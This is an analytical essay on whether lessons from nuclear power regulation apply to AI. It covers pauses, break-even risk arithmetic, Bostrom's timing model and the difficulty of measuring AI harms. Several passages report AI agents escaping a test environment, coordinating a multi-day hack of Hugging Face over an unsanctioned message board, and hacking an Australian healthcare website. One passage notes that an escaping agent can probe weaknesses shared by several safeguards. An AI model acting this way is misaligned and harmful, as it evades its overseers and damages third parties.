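Techdirt accepts that caution about nuclear power may have gone too far, but argues that Andreessen has cause and effect backwards. It blames careless early deployment for Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and those accidents for the restrictions that followed. It argues that the world would have far more reactors today if the industry had avoided meltdowns, and that AI companies that rush their products out risk the same backlash. The think tank CNAS (2025) similarly warns American policymakers that one large AI disaster could undermine public trust and stall innovation, and it opposes plans to dismantle the government's AI Safety Institute.

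The timing only partly supports this, because costs were already rising and utilities were cancelling reactors before Three Mile Island. Techdirt also imagines early reactors with a risk of "effectively zero", but critics of ALARA blame the high costs on the pursuit of zero risk. Still, the accident hurt the industry badly even though it exposed the plant's neighbours to very little radiation. An AI company could face a similar reaction to an accident with few victims, so it has a commercial reason for caution even if the reaction is unreasonable.

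### Match caution to the evidence

*Regulations based on vibes don't work*, a 2025 opinion article in The Hill, relies directly on the death rates. Its author, Emilia Javorsky, works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. She argues that incentives often shape public narratives about science more than data do, so governments can block innovations that would solve real problems and can neglect safeguards against real dangers. She calls the failure to expand nuclear power one of the great moral and strategic tragedies of the modern era, and attributes it to incentives rather than science.

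Her figures need some qualification. Her rate for oil, 18.4 deaths per TWh, matches Markandya and Wilkinson's figure for Europe. She ranks nuclear power as safer than wind, but the difference is too small for the data to support that ranking. She also writes that pollution from fossil fuels kills more than 8 million people a year, but that total includes deaths from vehicle, factory and heating pollution, which more reactors would have done little to reduce.

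Most people on all sides would accept that caution should match the evidence, but they disagree about what to do while evidence is scarce. Regulators can judge reactors on nearly 97,000 TWh of operation, but AI systems change so quickly that their past safety record may be a poor guide to new models. Andreessen treats the absence of proven harm as permission to go ahead, while someone who fears an unlikely catastrophe sees it as a reason to test more first. Regret about nuclear power is compatible with wanting strict rules for AI, since Javorsky's own institute published the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

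### Run AI companies like nuclear plants

In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced in *The Atlantic* that he had resigned. He wants frontier AI companies to operate more like nuclear plants and airports, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen 2026, *Former OpenAI Employee Says AI Should Be Regulated Like Nuclear Power Plants*). Robinson argues that people will inevitably make mistakes, so no single mistake should be able to cause a disaster.

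He points to an incident earlier in 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own) attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* quotes him as blaming such failures on "the speed and flexibility with which people operate". In 2023, when Aaronson advised waiting for visible harm, the worst he could report was a chatbot that declared its love for a journalist and misled users about the year.

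In an interview described in Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, Robinson argued that governments must regulate advanced AI much as they regulate nuclear power or aviation. But he doesn't think new laws would be enough. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he sees the problem as one of culture and wants a new science of controlling autonomous AI. OpenAI responded that it is tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models, according to Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026).

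Redundant safeguards reduce risk most when they fail independently. If three independent safeguards each fail once in 100 attempts, all three will fail together once in a million attempts. If a single cause can defeat all three, the chance may be close to one in 100. Fukushima had backup generators, but the tsunami flooded the basements that housed them. This problem is harder with AI agents, because an agent trying to escape can search for a weakness that several safeguards share.

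Robinson writes of this kind of care, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do." That is plausible for planning, staffing and backup systems. But AI developers have no theory of their models comparable to the well-tested physics that nuclear engineers can use to predict how a reactor will fail. This is presumably why Robinson also wants a new science.

In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an October 2026 Live Science essay, Akhil Bhardwaj thinks the nuclear industry's self-regulation offers AI companies a blueprint. He describes the largest AI companies as hostages of one another, since a reckless company puts pressure on its rivals to follow. He cites as a warning a rogue AI that hacked a government healthcare website in Australia. He still considers government regulation essential, but thinks companies can act sooner.

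His phrase echoes *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's book about the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American nuclear companies founded INPO after the Three Mile Island accident to inspect plants and share lessons from their operation. In 1977, 18 months before the accident, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling water. They recovered in time, but nobody clearly warned other plants, and the same sequence led to the meltdown at Three Mile Island. AI companies could copy INPO's sharing of lessons fairly directly, by telling each other about near misses.

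The weakness of self-regulation is that companies can stay out. Futurism reports that several nuclear startups have avoided INPO's requests to join. INPO also had the backing of the NRC, which could shut down a plant, so Bhardwaj's blueprint may not work without the government regulation he calls essential.

Copying nuclear regulation would have drawbacks. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2023 that regulation usually prevents the bad thing it targets but also prevents good things, and he used the NRC as an example. Three Mile Island is a partial counterexample to the first half of that claim. The NRC began work in 1975, licensed the reactor in 1978 and did not prevent the meltdown in 1979, which Reason's *We Need More Three Mile Islands* (2024) attributes to mechanical malfunctions that people then made much worse. No American power reactor has melted down since, and the NRC's record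 on preventing large releases of radiation is good, because the containment building at Three Mile Island held. An AI regulator that hoped to contain failures in the same way would need equally strong containment around the models, but OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment.

### Restraint without disaster

Jeffrey Heninger agrees that regulation stopped nuclear construction in the United States, and sees this as evidence that societies can hold back AI too. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, he imagines telling someone in 1978 that the country would build no new nuclear plants until 2023. In 1973, the government had forecast that reactors would supply more than half of American electricity by 2000. The listener might have predicted a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state. None of these happened. Nuclear power's share of electricity settled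 at about 20%, and the economy kept growing.

Heninger is answering people who expect a future without advanced AI to be grim. Alexander, for instance, had estimated an over 50% chance of death or severe decline within a century without AI, and about a 20% chance that AI destroys the world. Matthew Barnett had argued that an indefinite pause would probably require a worldwide police state. People who share Barnett's worry expect that research would move to permissive countries and that better algorithms would let people build powerful AI on personal computers.

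Heninger replies that clusters of innovation rarely move elsewhere when regulation crushes them. He thinks American rules slowed reactor design worldwide, and notes that two of China's newest reactor types descend from German and American designs from the 1960s. AI also depends on specialised hardware, and only a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of the supply chain, so governments have somewhere to apply controls. He acknowledges that software is easy to copy and that researchers can work from anywhere. He also admits that the Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons after signing treaties against them, and that most of his examples of restraint have lasted only about 50 years.

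Whether the United States avoided a disaster depends on what one counts. Heninger's earlier estimate of 2,000 to 20,000 lives a year would add up to 60,000 to 600,000 over 30 years. Andreessen and Heninger largely agree about what happened, but Andreessen calls the loss of nuclear power a catastrophe and Heninger calls it muddling along. Heninger needs to show only that the loss was survivable, because he is weighing it against a risk of extinction.

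His example is weaker on another point, because France, South Korea and China kept building reactors after American construction stalled. If AI could cause a global catastrophe, a pause that some countries didn't join might not prevent it.

### Can a pause end?

Barnett also worries that a pause meant to be temporary might become permanent. He points to Germany, where the government responded to Fukushima with a three-month moratorium that turned into a phase-out. The last German reactors closed in 2023.

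Germany's decision in 2011, however, restored an older policy rather than simply letting a moratorium drift. Parliament had legislated a phase-out in 2002, and Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives only months before the Fukushima accident. Other countries restarted reactors after shutdowns. Japan began restarting some in 2015, under standards set by a new regulator. In the United States, the Tennessee Valley Authority restarted the Sequoyah reactors in 1988 and the last one at Browns Ferry in 2007, 22 years after shutting it down. In both countries the owners knew what they had to fix. A government that wanted an AI pause to end could likewise announce at the start what developers must demonstrate before they resume, though Browns Ferry suggests that this may not make the pause short.

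A company's own pause can be much shorter. Constantin notes that OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model in late September 2026 because it failed safety tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

### Was nuclear power simply over-regulated?

Contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum, where Barnett published his case about pauses, have debated whether "nuclear was over-regulated, so don't do that to AI" oversimplifies the history. It does, because it lumps together measures that had different costs and prevented different harms, such as limits on tiny routine radiation doses, rule changes during construction, and inspections of working plants. Someone can consider the first two excessive and still want inspectors inside AI companies.

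People who reject the slogan can oversimplify too. Cheap gas and poor management also hurt the nuclear industry, but that doesn't excuse rules that made builders tear out finished work. An AI regulator would be doing the equivalent if it changed a safety standard after a company had trained a model to meet it. It would sometimes have good reason to, though, because testers may discover a model's dangers only once the model exists.

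## When would the nuclear lesson apply to AI?

The case against nuclear caution is strongest where coal plants ran in place of reactors. The harm of going without reactors is known there, since researchers can estimate how many people coal smoke kills. Even high estimates put the death toll of the worst nuclear accident in the tens of thousands. The industry has decades of accident records and could correct its mistakes after each accident. At least some of the rules probably caused more deaths than they prevented. The lesson applies to AI only to the extent that these conditions hold for AI too.

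### Checking AI against the conditions

Self-driving cars come close to meeting all five. Human drivers kill more than a million people a year worldwide, so holding back a safer car does known harm. A single crash kills few people, regulators can compare crash rates with those of human drivers, and a company can fix its software or recall its cars. A faulty update could affect a whole fleet at once, but the harm would still be limited. If the cars prove safer than human drivers, a regulator who keeps them off the road until they never crash would make the mistake critics attribute to the NRC.

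The nuclear lesson is much harder to apply to the most capable general-purpose models, because the harm of going without them has to be forecast. Coal plants were already killing people when governments closed reactors, but nobody can say which deaths a year's delay in AI would cause.

In the worst case, AI may also cause human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a worldwide ban on building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) because they think it gambles with the entire species. But in *Are you anti-technology?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they champion nuclear energy and even approve of London's coal-fired industrialisation, despite the lung cancer it caused. For people who consider extinction by AI a fantasy, the nuclear comparison is much closer.

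Nuclear companies could learn from Three Mile Island because they survived it. Some AI errors can also be corrected. For example, an employer can withdraw a biased hiring tool. But *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast to develop AI, defines the catastrophe it models as an irreversible loss of human control.

The last condition, that rules do more harm than they prevent, has to be judged separately for each rule, by estimating its harms and benefits. A month of testing before release, for example, does far less harm than an indefinite ban.

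### The break-even point

Suppose that caution costs F lives, through what people go without or use instead, and that a catastrophe would kill L people. Caution breaks even when

cut in the probability of catastrophe = F / L.

Jarvis and colleagues estimate that Germany's reactor closures caused about 1,100 deaths a year. To prevent as many deaths as they caused, the closures would have had to cut the chance of an accident that killed 60,000 people, the highest estimate for Chernobyl, by about 1.8 percentage points a year (1,100 / 60,000). They could not have done so, because the accident estimates that Jarvis and colleagues cite imply a chance of at most about 0.05% a year for all of Germany's reactors. At that probability, the accident would have had to kill more than two million people for the closures to break even.

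The figures for AI have to be invented. Suppose that a year's delay would prevent AI from saving one million lives, and that a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people. The delay then breaks even if it cuts the probability of catastrophe by 1,000,000 / 8,000,000,000, which is 0.0125 percentage points, or one chance in 8,000. The loss of life from delay is about 900 times Germany's, but the necessary cut in probability is almost 150 times smaller because so many more lives are at stake.

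The next table shows how the answer changes. Everything in the AI rows is hypothetical except the 62 million, roughly the number of people who die each year from all causes.

| Case | Lives forgone | Lives at stake | Break-even cut, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| German closures, per year | 1,100 | 60,000 | 1.8 |
| One year's delay in AI | 1 million | 8 billion | 0.0125 |
| Same delay, worst case limited to 100 million deaths | 1 million | 100 million | 1 |
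| Same delay, worst case limited to 1 million deaths | 1 million | 1 million | 100 |
| Delay forgoes every death that AI could conceivably prevent | 62 million | 8 billion | 0.78 |

If the worst case were one million deaths, the delay would have to cut the probability of catastrophe from 100% to zero to prevent as many deaths as it caused. Anyone confident that AI can cause only limited accidents should therefore worry about overcaution much as critics of nuclear regulation do.

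### Does delay reduce the risk?

If a delay doesn't reduce the risk at all, it causes a million deaths in this example and prevents none, however many lives are at stake. Closing a reactor certainly removes most of the danger that it will melt down, but nobody knows how much safer a year's pause would make AI.

Models have to assume how much a pause would reduce the risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) supposes that a 12-month pause would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. If the starting probability is 5%, the same proportional reduction in hazard lowers it to 1.9%. That 3.1-point reduction is still about 250 times the break-even figure of 0.0125 points, and four times the break-even figure that assumes AI would have prevented every death in the world. Because the effect of the pause is assumed, these results are not evidence that a real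 pause would work.

A pause may also create risks. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper by Bostrom (2026), lists more than a dozen ways it could backfire. Research could move into military programmes. Computer hardware could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances abruptly once it ends. A false alarm could make people less willing to pause later, when a pause would help more.

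Existing models would remain dangerous during a ban on training new ones. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, part of the danger builds up for every month that a capable model is in use. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%.

The low threshold doesn't justify every pause, because the formula uses the net cut in risk. If a delay removed 0.05 points of risk but added 0.04 by pushing research into secret programmes, the net cut would be 0.01 points, less than the 0.0125 needed.

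### Now, later or never

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to draw attention to the danger of extinction from AI, now argues that long delays are usually a mistake for people alive today. He counts years of life. Without superintelligence, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is now or never, and launching carries a probability x of killing everyone, then launching raises life expectancy when

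(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below 97%.

Waiting is better than never launching. If the risk starts at 20% and safety research removes a tenth of it each year, the best wait under Bostrom's formula is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best wait is about nine years. If research removes only 1% of the risk each year, the best choice under the formula is to launch immediately even at 50%, since people would die waiting for very little extra safety. He expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study a finished system, so he favours developing the system quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

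The model probably overstates the deaths from a short delay by a factor of about three. It assumes a constant death rate and an average of 40 remaining years of life, which means that 2.5% of people die each year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.8% of the world's population a year.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whose inclusion would greatly increase what is at stake. Bostrom acknowledges the omission and says he is leaving future people for later work. Haggstrom also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. This objection is harder for Bostrom to answer, because a gain in average life expectancy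 doesn't give a company the right to risk everyone's lives.

### Betting everything

Scott Alexander made a simpler case for treating AI differently in *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (2023), a reply to Aaronson on Astral Codex Ten. He agrees that technology is a great bet and that societies have lost a lot by restricting it. But he argues that "you never bet everything you've got on a bet, even when it's great", and that developing a technology that could destroy the world means betting everything.

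The title refers to the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing repeated bets. Putanumonit's *Kelly Bet on Everything* (2020) explains that for even-money bets, the gambler should stake a share of the bankroll equal to the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. With a 75% chance of winning, that share is 75% − 25%, or half.

Suppose the gambler instead stakes everything ten times in a row. The chance of winning all ten rounds is 0.75^10, or 5.6%, and the money then grows 1,024-fold. A single loss ruins the gambler. The average result is about 58 times the starting sum, but it comes entirely from that 5.6% of cases. A gambler who stakes half the money each time will most likely win eight rounds and lose two, which multiplies the money by 6.4. Putanumonit adds that people who are unsure of their odds should bet less than the rule allows. This applies to AI because nobody is sure of the odds.

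One of several objections from Alexander's readers was that the Kelly rule maximises expected utility only if utility is logarithmic, so that each doubling of wealth is worth the same. Someone who values every extra dollar equally should stake everything each time. This objection is correct. Another problem is that the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the rule taken literally forbids any chance of total ruin, however small the chance or large the reward. But Alexander's conclusion doesn't depend on the rule. In the break-even calculation above, every life counts equally, and a small cut in the risk of extinction can still justify a harmful delay.

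Another reader argued that AI research is a million separate projects. If so, following the Kelly rule would mean taking small steps, then larger ones if they go well. That is good advice for chatbots, diagnostic tools and reactors. It helps less if one step might produce a system that people can't control, because developers may not know beforehand which step that is. Better tests would help. In one version of Bostrom's model, developers launch sooner when tests go well and wait longer when they go badly, but he assumes that the tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

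A third reader argued that refusing a technology is the real 100% bet, since it stakes everything on the critics being right. Refusal can be disastrous if AI would have prevented a pandemic or a war. But a government can usually reverse a ban, unlike an extinction. The objection is strongest against a permanent ban, and for people who would die before a temporary one ended.

Opponents of nuclear power also feared catastrophe, and one reader thought they had probably put similar odds on it. If so, Alexander would have to show that their fears were unreasonable at the time, for reasons that don't apply to AI. He has a fairly good answer for reactor accidents, because engineers know how much radioactive material a reactor holds, and it can't multiply or try to escape. He has a weaker answer to the fear that civilian reactors would help more countries build nuclear weapons. Death rates from electricity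 generation don't refute it, and a nuclear war could kill far more people than any reactor accident.

The remaining objection is that people could justify banning anything by inventing a probability of catastrophe. One reader asked whether physicists should stop looking for new particles in case they destroy the universe. The break-even formula does rule out delay when the risk is small enough. If the chance of catastrophe is one in a million, even eliminating it would save only 8,000 lives on average, far fewer than the million lost to the delay in the example. But if someone simply asserts a chance of one in 1,000, the formula will justify the delay if it removes more than an eighth of the risk.

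Estimates of AI risk vary too widely to show whether the nuclear lesson applies. Fortune (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, puts the chance of human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20%, and that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, sees a 25% chance that the future goes very badly. These are judgements about different events, and neither includes an estimate of how much a particular rule would help. A regulator should ask for that estimate, and the reasons behind it, before imposing a costly delay.

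### Zero is not the best amount of regulation

Even if every nuclear rule since 1970 had gone too far, AI could still need rules. Matthew Yglesias makes this point in his newsletter Slow Boring, in a reply to Andreessen's manifesto. He uses the term "techno-optimist's fallacy" for reasoning from the true claim that technological progress has greatly improved human life to the conclusion that every new technology is good. His counterexample is more efficient production of fentanyl.

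Yglesias agrees that activists exaggerated the dangers of reactors and that the resulting rules made nuclear power uneconomic. He still thinks reactors need regulation, because careless disposal of nuclear waste would be very harmful. One of his readers replied that techno-optimists accept that some technologies are bad but don't trust activists and officials to decide which. That is a better argument, and the history of the NRC gives it some support. It supports writing rules that leave officials less discretion, but it doesn't show that companies would choose better when other people bear the risk.

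Governments can also be cautious without delaying AI, by paying for safety research while development continues. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that even if the risk were only about 1%, a planner acting for everyone's benefit would give up at least 10% of consumption each year to avoid it. The calculation doesn't show that spending this much would avoid the risk, but actual spending is so small that there is ample room to increase it and see how much it helps.

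### Why AI has no deaths per terawatt-hour

A kilowatt-hour from a coal plant does the same work as one from a reactor, so dividing deaths by electricity gives a fair comparison. AI has no such unit, because a chatbot's answer, a forged video and a cancer diagnosis have little in common. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, shows that choosing a unit is difficult even within medicine. Analysts could divide harms by the number of outputs a model produces, clinical decisions it informs, or patients whose care involves it. One hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, so the same death could give a rate hundreds of times lower per output than per patient.

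Rising counts of AI incidents are hard to interpret without a measure of how much people use AI. TIME reports that incidents of malicious AI use have risen eightfold since 2022. But people also use AI far more than they did then, and journalists pay it more attention, so the risk per use might have risen or fallen. Santoro notes that almost all of the largest American companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI shapes.

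Attribution is unsettled too. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) examined 499 publicly reported incidents and found that most harmed people who had not used the system. A rate per user would not show the risk to those people. Benefits are no easier to convert into lives saved. In a simulation described in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), an AI system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for general physicians with reference materials, but the test did not measure whether patients would live longer. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluation group METR, describes how OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face. There is no common unit for weighing better diagnoses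 against a break-in like that.

The AI catastrophe that people fear most has never happened. Four years without one are weak evidence of safety, because even if the chance were 20% each year, there would be a 41% chance of avoiding a catastrophe for four years. People could never observe a record that included human extinction, because no one would survive it.

Researchers are trying to better measure the harms that do occur. The AI Incident Database, MIT FutureTech and Arcadia Impact are working together to estimate rates of harm and the scale of deployment, so they can tell a rare problem from one that is spreading. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* scores each incident from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) across ten types of harm, including physical injury and financial loss. The scores help people find serious cases, but adding them up would not give a death toll.

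Measures for single uses of AI, such as crash rates for self-driving cars, are more promising. Santoro suggests that hospitals could log every AI recommendation and the clinician's response, which would give a rate of bad outcomes per AI-assisted decision. Researchers would then need to compare these patients with similar patients treated without AI, because AI may be used more often for sicker patients, who are more likely to die with or without it.
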